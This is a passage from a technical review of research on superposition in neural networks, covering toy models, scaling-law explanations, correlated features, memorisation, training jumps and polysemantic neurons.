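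The k² result describes how the required width grows, but it gives no useful figure for the 10,000-feature experiment. For k = 50, k² log n is about 23,000 before any constant, while 10,000 dimensions are enough to give every feature its own. The proof of the lower bound also assumes that ε is larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√n, which is 7.9 here, although no feature value is larger than 1. Under the upper bound, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when n is very large compared with k.

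### Loss and width in language models

Language models' loss reliably falls as they get larger, roughly as a power of model size. This pattern is called a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important part of the explanation. Two of the three also worked on the later study of the critical width, so the two papers are not fully independent.

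The experiments use the same basic network with up to 10,240 features. Some features are more common than others, and each input usually has one active feature on average. A term in the training procedure controls the amount of superposition. In weak superposition, this term shrinks the feature vectors, so the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. In strong superposition, it pushes every feature vector towards a length of 1, so the network stores all the features with some overlap.

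In weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from dropped features and is proportional to their total frequency. If the network stores the m most common features, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps. Squared errors are proportional to squared overlaps, which average about 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. Fitting the loss to 1/m^a gave a = 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

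The exponent depends on feature frequency when a few features are much more common than the rest. For α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent of roughly 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that only about m²/2 features can have small overlaps, and that the remaining, rarer features account for most of the loss. They present the exponent rule as an observation and their explanation as rough. In wider networks, where m²/2 exceeded the number of features, the exponent rose less than the rule predicts.

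The two toy studies also differ on the effect of E. Liu and colleagues varied E from 1 to about 7.5 and found that the loss was roughly proportional to it, whereas the formula from Guo and colleagues grows almost as E². The difference may come from the range Liu and colleagues studied. The E² formula assumes that many features are active together. When only about one is active at a time, the interference on each input doesn't depend much on E, so only the number of errors grows.

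To compare the toy network with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature. They took the token's vector from the language model head, the matrix that turns the final hidden vector into a score for each possible next token. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every token's vector had substantial length, although the vocabularies are far larger than the hidden dimension m, so they place the models in strong superposition. The mean squared cosine between token vectors was roughly 1/m, but the data were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent α close to 1, and at that exponent the toy network's loss falls as 1/m.

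They then measured the models' losses on four text datasets and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

The constant L₀ is the loss that greater width would not remove, such as loss due to the unpredictability of language. It has a separate value for each combination of model family and dataset, while C and a are the same for all of them. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind, combining a published scaling law for the number of parameters with the relation between parameters and width gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

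Both exponents are close to the toy network's 1, though each is about two error margins below it. In these model families, wider models also have more parameters, growing roughly as m^2.5, and usually more layers. A fit to width also picks up the effects of those changes, so it does not show that overlap causes the loss to fall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that process the text must also contribute to the loss. They argue that this contribution should fall at a similar rate if designers balance depth against width, but they did not measure it separately.

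The token directions are also weak evidence for the proposed cause. Random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/m too, so finding that value doesn't show that training arranged the directions to reduce interference. Liu and colleagues connect overlaps to a language model's loss by assuming that the final hidden vector points exactly along the correct token's direction. This leaves out any error in working out which token should come next. The measurements also cover only output tokens, so they don't show how a model stores more abstract features in its middle layers.

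Other mechanisms can also make loss fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues discuss one in which many parameters do the same job with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. They think this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary, but the exponent alone can't distinguish it from superposition. Liu and colleagues compared existing models. A more direct test would train language models that differ only in width, or only in how much their token directions overlap.

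## Features that occur together

In nearly all the experiments so far, each feature switched on independently of the others. Real features are rarely independent, since a picture that contains fur, for example, is likely to contain ears and eyes too. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested two extreme kinds of dependence in the ReLU output model.

In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all zero, depending on a single random draw. When they are active, each takes an independent value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature, chosen at random, is active at a time.

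### Opposite, perpendicular or side by side

Most of these experiments used two hidden dimensions so that the feature directions could be plotted in a plane. Four features fit into a plane as two antipodal pairs, so the only open question is which features are paired.

When a network was trained on two pairs of correlated features, the features in each pair ended up at right angles to each other, and each was opposite a feature from the other pair. When the features in each pair were anticorrelated instead, they ended up opposite each other.

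The loss explains both results. As in the two-feature network, an antipodal pair with no bias makes errors only when both features are active, and the expected squared error is then 1/3. Features from different correlated sets are active together with probability p², so pairing across sets gives a total loss of 2p²/3. Members of the same correlated set are always active together, so pairing them gives a total loss of 2p/3. This loss is no better than that from dropping one feature from each set, and at p = 0.05 it is 20 times the loss from pairing across sets. Members of an anticorrelated set are never active together, so placing them opposite each other reconstructs all four features exactly, however often the sets are active.

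With three pairs of correlated features, there is no longer enough room to keep every pair perpendicular and free of strong interference. The networks arranged the six features as a hexagon, with the features in each pair next to each other. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form this hexagon.

A positive overlap does less harm between correlated features because the neighbour's value roughly predicts the feature's own. For a regular hexagon with no bias and directions of squared length 2/3, the output for the first feature is 2a/3 + b/3 when only one set is active, with values a and b. This is correct on average but understates the difference between a and b. If the two features were opposite each other, b would be subtracted from a.

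### Merging into the average

When there is even less room, the two members of a set can share the same direction. The network then stores only their sum and loses the difference between them.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, would do the same. It keeps the directions along which the data varies most and discards the rest. For two correlated features a and b, the first principal component is (a + b)/√2 and the second is (a − b)/√2. The second has a variance of p/12, and the first has about seven times as much when the features are sparse.

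If a correlated pair has only one dimension, merging the two features is the best of the simple options. Each output is then (a + b)/2, and the total loss is p/12. Without a bias, dropping one feature or placing the two opposite each other gives a loss of p/3, four times as much.

Elhage and colleagues then varied p for the three correlated pairs in two dimensions. The pairs merged one after another as the features became denser:

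| Activation probability p | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | hexagon, no pair merged |
| about 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| about 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| about 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above about 0.5 | closest to PCA |

The choice is less obvious here than in one dimension, because the hexagon preserves some information about all six features. When one pair is active, the regular hexagon described above has an expected squared error of 1/18, compared with 1/12 for three merged pairs spaced 120 degrees apart. So the hexagon is better when different pairs are rarely active at the same time.

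The order reverses when two pairs are active, with an expected error of roughly 0.48 for the hexagon and 0.43 for the merged pairs. In the hexagon, one feature from each pair is directly opposite a feature from the other pair and loses most of its reading. Merging splits the error equally between the two features of each pair, which helps because squared error penalises one large mistake more than two smaller ones. Among inputs with any active pair, the share with more than one rises from 5% at p = 0.05 to 33% at p = 0.3. These figures leave out the bias, which matters more on dense data, so they explain the direction of the change but not the exact thresholds.

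Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. Stronger correlation favours PCA, greater sparsity favours superposition, and features that are both sparse and correlated can produce a mixture of the two.

### Perpendicular within each set

Larger networks also avoid overlap between correlated features when possible. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. The feature directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. The network stored twenty features in ten dimensions, but there was hardly any interference when only one set was active.

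If real networks did the same, researchers could choose a narrow range of inputs, such as pictures of animals, and treat the features active there as if they were not in superposition. That might justify using methods like PCA, which can't separate overlapping features in general. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local non-superposition" assumption.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also explains why an account that works only while one set of features is active would not be enough for its main purpose, making reliable statements about a model's safety. Such statements have to hold for every input the model normally receives, and for unusual ones too, but this account does not cover inputs that combine several sets. The assumption that only one set is active at a time also comes from data in which each set switches on as a block.

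Correlations can also lead networks trained on the same kind of data to group their features alike. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this undermines an idea they had raised for detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. The comparison would work if every network grouped features at random, because only the meaningful groupings would recur.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compressed evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and had to pick the class with the most evidence. They report that correlations in the inputs constrain the arrangement of features, so networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The share that also worked on another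 network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike.

### Correlations taken from real text

The correlated feature sets used in 2022 are very simple. Words in real text occur together in much more varied patterns. For example, "January" is often near "February", sometimes near "snow" and rarely near "verb". Prieto and colleagues built a data set that keeps these patterns and still has known features.

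Prieto and colleagues built a set-up they call Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one coordinate per word, which is 1 if the word appears there and 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation. The network was the ReLU output model, with every word equally important.

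### How overlap can help

An extreme case shows how interference can be useful. Suppose two features always have the same value a, and the network stores both along one dimension with weights of 1/√2. The first feature's own signal contributes only a/2 to its output. Interference from the second feature adds the other a/2, which brings the output to the correct value, a.

Prieto and colleagues generalise this to any number of features. If all the variation in the data lies in a subspace of at most m dimensions, the best linear network projects onto that subspace and makes no error. For features measured from their means, the interference in the output for feature i is then

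(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

The overlap between two features' directions reflects how the features vary together, so each contributes to the other's output in proportion to what they share. These contributions supply the part of xᵢ that feature i's own signal leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The correlated pairs in the 2022 paper benefit only partly, because the two values in a pair vary independently once the pair is active, and merging them loses the difference between them. Real text is somewhere in between. A fairly small number of principal components captures much, but not all, of the variation in which words appear, so some of the interference helps and some is still error.

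### Narrow networks and weight decay

To see when a ReLU network uses constructive interference, Prieto and colleagues first trained networks on twelve artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. Each input has a position on the circle, and features near that position are likely to be active. By default, about four of the twelve are active at once.

A linear network with two dimensions learns the circle, as does the ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions. From six dimensions up to about ten, the ReLU network switches to antipodal pairs. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit into such pairs. Features on opposite sides of the circle almost never occur together, so they are well suited to pairing, like the anticorrelated sets. As the width approaches twelve, each feature gets its own dimension, and the circle disappears from the weights.

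Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours constructive interference. If a model stores n features separately and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each feature needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to only m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the first sum is about 50 times the second. Weight decay therefore favours the projection, provided the data has enough shared structure for it to reconstruct the words reasonably well.

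The networks trained on Wikipedia text fit this account. With 200 dimensions and no weight decay, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. One cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They identified the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, and the clusters also appeared with two other mapping methods.

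Even words that the network stored poorly, with an R² below 0.3, formed clusters by meaning. The network placed them near related words but gave them too little capacity to be told apart.

### Christmas, the Beatles and the months

Prieto and colleagues tested whether interference helped with particular words by comparing each word's output in real passages with its output when it was the only active word. If interference were purely harmful, the output would be best when the word was active alone.

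The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 on validation text, but it barely reconstructed these words when they appeared alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The output for "Christmas" was only 0.2 when the word appeared alone, and words such as "December" and "Day" brought it closer to 1.

The network still needs its ReLU and negative biases when features occur together. A passage about the Beatles' songs and members raises the ReLU's input for the word "Beatles" whether or not the word appears, and the negative bias keeps the output at zero when it doesn't. The bias also weakens the output for "Christmas" when that word appears in a passage about something unrelated. In effect, the network reconstructs a word partly from its context.

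In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. PCA on the input data's coordinates for the twelve months also gives a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards those of the months they occur with. If a passage contains all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, so a list of months does not trigger that feature.

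A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two of their directions were exactly perpendicular, so the months count as being in linear superposition. But any overlap, however small, is enough to pass this test, so even a feature with a dimension almost to itself would pass. The comparison between words alone and words in context is better evidence that interference is helping.

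Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and circles when they used text from the wider web, and in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained to predict which words had appeared so far. They argue that the same mechanism can explain similar clusters and circles in full language models. The resemblance makes this plausible, but the small transformer's task was very close to the original one, and a language model must do much more than remember which words it has read.

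Circles can also arise without correlated features. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranged them in circles by representing them with their sines and cosines, although no pair of numbers in its data was more common than another. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for those sines and cosines, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only those directions instead, it fell to 3%. The circular arrangement exists because the network uses it to calculate. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the order around a circle matches how often its members occur together before attributing the circle to superposition.

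### How much interference is still noise

In these experiments, when features are correlated and space is limited, some overlaps carry information, and a network that removed them would reconstruct its input less well. This revises the assumption that a network should always keep overlaps small and remove any remaining interference. The idea was already present in the 2022 results, where correlated features sat side by side and then merged. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect and show that it matters for correlations found in real text.

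One study found correlated features at right angles and the other found them clustered, mostly because the number of dimensions available for the features differed. In both studies, correlated features had separate directions when there were enough dimensions and shared directions when there were not. Weight decay made sharing more common. Shi and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the full distribution of the features and on the training objective, not just on correlation.

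The account of interference as noise still fits much of what happened in the text networks. In a network with 800 dimensions and using a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 that needed a non-linear decoder. The 522 were the most frequent words. Frequency also affects how wide a network must be before a group of words stops sharing directions. As the networks became wider, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

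There is no complete theory yet of when each mechanism dominates. Prieto and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with networks that use separate weights for storing and reading features. Cowsik and colleagues, whose solution for large networks assumes independent features, suggest starting with data in which each feature is correlated with only a few others, since the loss might still be simple enough to calculate.

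## Limited data, local minima and chance

Most of the toy networks described so far trained on new inputs at every step, so no example was repeated. Most of the explanations compared arrangements by the lowest loss each could reach. A real training run usually has a fixed set of examples, and it can end in an arrangement that doesn't have the lowest possible loss. The result then depends on the data set, the training settings and the random starting weights as well as on the features.

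### Storing examples instead of features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the ReLU output model on fixed data sets of T examples, with T ranging from fewer than 30 to more than 5,000. The inputs had n = 10,000 features, each active with probability p = 0.001, so about ten were active in each example. The network had only m = 2 hidden dimensions. They rescaled every input to length 1 and trained for 50,000 steps, using the whole data set at each step.

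When Henighan and colleagues trained the network on small data sets, the columns of W were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples, h = Wx, formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had given each example a direction, as other toy networks do for features. They measured the fraction of a dimension each example occupied by applying the formula for feature dimensionality to the examples' hidden vectors instead of the columns of W. Each example occupied 2/T of a dimension, as expected for T directions spread evenly over a plane.

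A polygon works for any number of examples if no two of them share an active feature. With these settings, two random examples share one about 1% of the time. Each feature is then active in at most one example, so its output only has to respond to that example's corner. No other corner lies as far in that direction, so a negative bias can remove the response to the others. The network also has to lengthen the hidden vectors to make up for the bias. For exact recall of T examples, the vectors' squared length must be at least 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)), which is 1.4 for five examples and 46 for thirty. The trained vectors were longest at about 30 examples and much shorter on larger data sets.

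The same trick works less well for features because their values vary. A bias large enough to separate thirty neighbours would also remove all the feature's own weak values. A memorised example always has the same strength, so the bias can be matched to it exactly.

On large data sets, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. On data sets of intermediate size, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent. Henighan and colleagues trained four networks at each size, each on a different random data set, and the rise was clear in the average loss.

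The rise is small in the original experiment. Every input has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. According to Adam Jermyn, who repeated the experiment in a comment on the paper by Henighan and colleagues, the published loss peaks at about 1.01. Even with plenty of data, five features out of 10,000 account for only about 0.05% of the loss, so a two-dimensional network is nearly useless at this task whatever it stores. The effect also occurs with more than two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied m and found regions where more data or a larger network increased the loss on new inputs. With m = 4, more training enlarged the rise, and strong weight decay removed it.

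Jermyn found the same three regimes at different dataset sizes. His networks stopped memorising cleanly at about 100 examples instead of 700, and began to learn features at about 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those sizes, the loss on new inputs reached 5,000. Neither he nor the original authors could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features and less sparse data, and with other loss functions. The change from storing examples to storing features is therefore well supported, but the dataset sizes at which it happens remain uncertain.

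Jermyn then tested two explanations for when a network switches from memorisation to learning features. Stronger weight decay did not make the switch happen earlier, which counts against the first explanation, that memorisation fails because weight decay keeps the weights too small. The second is that features become learnable once each has appeared several times in different combinations. Networks trained at very different sparsities support this, because they all switched when each feature had appeared roughly ten times, although the match was less close with more hidden dimensions.

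A network can also store features and individual examples together. When Jermyn included one example five times in a data set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four features, instead of five features. A rough calculation explains why a few repeats can be enough. If a data set has T examples and n features, each active with probability p, storing a feature gets its value right in the roughly Tp examples where it is active. An example has about np active features, so memorising one that appears R times gets about Rnp values right. This is more than Tp when R exceeds T/n, which is 3 here. His experiments on larger data sets fitted a threshold of about 0.4 T/n, while those on smaller data sets needed more than T/n repeats.

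Unlike features, training examples are known even for networks trained on real data. Chris Olah, one of the original authors, used this to look for memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. He used a version of example dimensionality that allows for examples with several active features. Most examples had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be oddly drawn digits. Olah called these results far from conclusive.

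### Training in steps

Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature while training a network on unlimited data. The network had many identical features, all of which ended up either in antipodal pairs, with a dimensionality of 1/2, or with a dimensionality of 0. During training, some features jumped between levels and swapped places with others, rather than drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly at these jumps, slightly at the first and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. The OpenAI replication included this experiment but not the conjecture about larger networks.

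"Toy Models of Superposition" also tracks how a network learns to represent six features in three dimensions, where each feature's direction can be plotted as a point. The features came in two correlated sets of three. The network first learned the linear solution that PCA would give, in which the features of a set share a direction. The features in each set then moved apart. In the run shown, the six points formed a triangular antiprism (two parallel triangles, one turned relative to the other) and then an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Each change of shape was visible in the loss curve.

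The network learns the shared direction first because the data varies more along it. For a sparse set of three correlated features, the variance along their sum is about ten times the variance along any difference between them, so learning the sum reduces the loss faster. The final octahedron pairs features across sets for the same reason that applies to correlated pairs in a plane.

In some runs the network went straight to the antiprism, while in others it arranged the features in antipodal pairs early on. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which shape the directions happen to be closest to when the early phase ends. The octahedron still seemed to be a strong attractor, so in this case chance affected the route more than the final arrangement.

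### Predicting the jumps

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out where training can stall in the ReLU output model with two hidden dimensions. They studied the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature and the loss has an exact formula, even with biases. They used this formula to find critical points, which are settings of the weights and biases where the slope of the loss is zero. Training slows down near a critical point, but unless the point is a minimum, small changes to the weights and biases can still lower the loss.

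Regular polygons with four to eight corners turned out to be critical points, with any remaining features dropped. For six features, there are 18 families of critical points, which differ in the number of corners and in the biases. Three of them matter most here:

| Arrangement of six features | Loss | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature read as 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth feature read as its mean | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
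| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The last column is the local learning coefficient λ, a measure of how precisely the weights and biases must be set. In simple cases such as these, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change raises the loss. If the sixth feature has a negative bias and its output is always 0, its two weights and its bias can change a little without changing the loss. In the hexagon, all three must have exact values, so λ is 1.5 higher.

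Chen and colleagues first applied this to Bayesian learning, which doesn't follow a path through the weights. It assigns a probability to every possible setting, according to a prior and to how well the setting fits T examples. Most of the probability lies in the region with the lowest free energy,

F ≈ T·L + λ log T + c

where L is the loss at the region's critical point and c is roughly constant. With few examples, the term with λ favours the pentagon, because many slightly different settings work about equally well. As T grows, the loss term takes over and the hexagon wins. The formula puts the change at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the actual distribution, using ten data sets at each size, it happened between 600 and 700. That is a good match for a formula that strictly applies only to very large samples. Below 400 examples, their method of classifying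 the shapes became unreliable.

They then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. Some runs started near a square, to make early pauses easier to see, and another 400 started from weights sampled from the Bayesian distribution at T = 100. The loss curves levelled off at the values calculated for the critical points. One typical path went from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with the sixth feature read as its mean. The estimated complexity rose each time the loss dropped.

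But in the experiments, SGD never jumped from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one jump that the Bayesian analysis had predicted so well. The training sets had 1,000 examples, more than enough for the hexagon to dominate in the Bayesian calculation. A network that stays at the better pentagon has a loss 28% higher than the hexagon's. The jump may be possible but very unlikely at each step.

Chen and colleagues propose the reverse as well, that every jump seen in training corresponds to a Bayesian change between the same two arrangements. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the jumps they observed, and was inconclusive for those two. So the theory predicts the levels at which training can pause and the general direction of training, from simple arrangements with high loss to complex ones with low loss. It doesn't predict whether or when a network will jump.

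### Choosing the best of many runs

Because some runs end in a worse arrangement, researchers looking for the best one usually train many networks and show the network with the lowest loss. For one figure, Elhage and colleagues kept one of the 1,000 networks they trained at each sparsity. These networks had ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. The pentagons and the phase diagrams also came from selected runs. In some experiments, Henighan and colleagues also chose the run with the lowest training loss.

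Keeping only the best runs is reasonable if the question is what the loss favours. For example, the best weights follow the same pattern over whole ranges of sparsity, and noise from poor runs would have obscured this. Selection is least necessary in larger toy networks, because results were much more consistent with more than three dimensions. Two-dimensional networks are very hard to train, probably because directions in a plane can get past each other only by overlapping. Olah and Tom Henighan describe some that arranged memorised examples on two circles of different sizes and never merged the circles.

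The selected figures do not show how often training reaches the arrangements they depict. Even if only three runs in 1,000 reach a given arrangement, a batch of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Elhage and colleagues say that typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but give no frequencies. Typical and best solutions may differ most near a boundary in the phase diagram, where McGrath's loss surfaces suggest that training can easily miss the best minimum. The difference matters for comparisons with large networks, because their developers can rarely afford to train one many times and keep the best result.

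### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Neurons can also end up polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. It starts when the random initial weights happen to tie two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the tie.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a ReLU output model with no biases, at least as many hidden neurons as features (m ≥ n), one active feature per input, and a penalty of strength μ on the absolute size of the hidden activations. The penalty makes the neuron axes special even though the hidden layer has no activation function. Leaving out interference and constant factors, each weight w of feature i changes in size at the rate

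(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − μ

The first part is proportional to the weight, and the second is the same for every weight. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one with the largest starting weight.

Any two features compete for the same neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and this interference drives one of them off the neuron. Half the time the signs are opposite, and the two features form an antipodal pair. The ReLU then removes all their interference, so nothing in the loss separates them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features.

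With 256 features and 256 neurons, the expected number of mixed neurons is 64. It falls to four with 4,096 neurons and to one with 16,384. Experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons gave numbers close to these.

The result depends heavily on features never occurring together. If they did, an antipodal pair would produce errors that training could reduce by separating the two features. Most unrelated features in real data do occur together, though rarely, and it isn't clear how much co-occurrence would be enough to change the result.

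Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. Bereska and Gavves describe a related proposal by Marshall and Kirchner about dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout encourages a network to store features redundantly, and neurons that hold spare copies of several features are polysemantic.

### Training for single-purpose neurons

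If training can leave neurons mixed unnecessarily, a different training procedure might prevent this. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this idea in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using 512 features, each active with probability 1/64. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 inputs, from which the network had to recover them. The network's hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features. They presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

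Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features.

Monosemantic neurons had negative biases and polysemantic ones had positive biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases at about −1. No neuron was active at first, so there was no gradient to train on. The researchers therefore applied a small decay to the biases alone, which moved them towards zero until neurons began to activate, and switched it off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

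About 65 neurons stayed polysemantic. There were 33 with 32 inputs and 130 with 128 inputs. Jermyn and colleagues traced these neurons to a linear function of the inputs that adjusts the network's confidence in its outputs. Computing this function takes about as many neurons as there are inputs. The neurons that compute it respond to most features, and they would still do so if the network had more neurons.

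With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss, while above 512 they had a slightly lower one. Once the average number of active features reached twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a harder task, computing absolute values, a negative starting bias wasn't enough without a high learning rate or slower decay. Extra neurons require more computation, and an attempt to reduce this by removing connections raised the loss substantially.

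Jermyn and colleagues found that a penalty on activations made neurons monosemantic, with a somewhat higher loss than their own method. The same kind of penalty produces chance pairs in the networks with one active feature per input. These findings are compatible because the penalty concentrates each feature on few neurons but doesn't prevent two features from sharing a neuron. Jermyn and colleagues used data with eight active features per input on average, so sharing a neuron would often cause errors.

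### What a mixed neuron is evidence of

The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers treat polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. The rotated pair of features already showed that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The training results also show that this polysemanticity can come from the starting weights or the learning rate.

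Even real overlap between feature directions doesn't show that dimensions are scarce. The chance pairs are exactly opposite and a ReLU recovers both features, so they count as superposition under Prieto and colleagues' definition, even though the network could have given each feature its own neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that to support the stronger claim of scarcity, researchers have to show that a stated decoder can recover more than m features from m dimensions. A list of what each neuron responds to doesn't establish the number of features or the angles between them.

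Training the same network again from different starting weights can help identify chance pairs. These pairs should mostly change from run to run, unlike the groupings that correlated data produces.

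## Networks that compute as well as store

Most of the networks so far only had to reproduce their inputs. A layer in a real network also computes new features from the ones it receives, using neurons that each apply an activation function. To study this, Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer while keeping the old task, and then changed the task.

### A ReLU on the hidden layer

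The first of these networks computes

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU on the hidden layer gives that layer a privileged basis, so a researcher can read what each neuron stores from its row of W. Elhage and colleagues used m = 5 neurons and n = 10 features, where feature i has importance 0.75ⁱ.

As the features became sparser, the neurons went from storing one feature each to storing a few, and then more. At some sparsities, the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The changes seemed abrupt, as in the phase diagrams.

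This network's weakness is that it doesn't need a hidden ReLU to return its input. The ReLU only restricts how the network can store features. For instance, two features can no longer share a neuron as an antipodal pair. With weights of 1 and −1, the neuron's activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is zero whenever feature 2 is active alone, so feature 2 is lost.

Training therefore makes the hidden ReLU act linearly where possible. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them positive. With a large enough bias c, ReLU(Wx + c) equals Wx + c, and the output bias can subtract the constant, which gives the ReLU output model again. Without hidden biases, a network with enough features imitates a bias by averaging over many features. Elhage and colleagues kept the network very small partly to avoid this problem, which they consider a significant reason not to study this model.

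### Absolute values

Their next network had to output the absolute value of each feature, so non-zero values now ranged from −1 to 1. It has separate matrices for the two layers:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

This task needs the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer were linear, each output would be the ReLU of a weighted sum of the inputs. Such an output can't fall and then rise again as xᵢ increases, which |xᵢ| does. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute it exactly:

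|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 100 features, m = 40 neurons and importance 0.8ⁱ for feature i. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. The 20 most important features carry 99% of the total importance, so representing the others could reduce the loss only slightly. Even so, the networks represented more features than they had neurons when the data was sparse enough, whereas on dense data each neuron represented a single feature. Comparing losses across sparsities wouldn't show how much sharing neurons helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

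At intermediate sparsities, neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. Researchers have described neurons in language models that behave this way, although Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance only suggestive.

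### Sharing a neuron unequally

Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of one network that shared only a few neurons. Suppose a single neuron handles positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2. With input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1], either feature activates both outputs equally. The trained network instead used unequal weights, such as [2, −1/2] on the way in and [1/2, 2] on the way out:

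| Only active feature | Neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Each feature still produces the right value in its own output, because the product of its two weights has magnitude 1. The interference from feature 2 in output 1 has fallen from 1 to 1/4, but the interference from feature 1 in output 2 has risen from 1 to 4.

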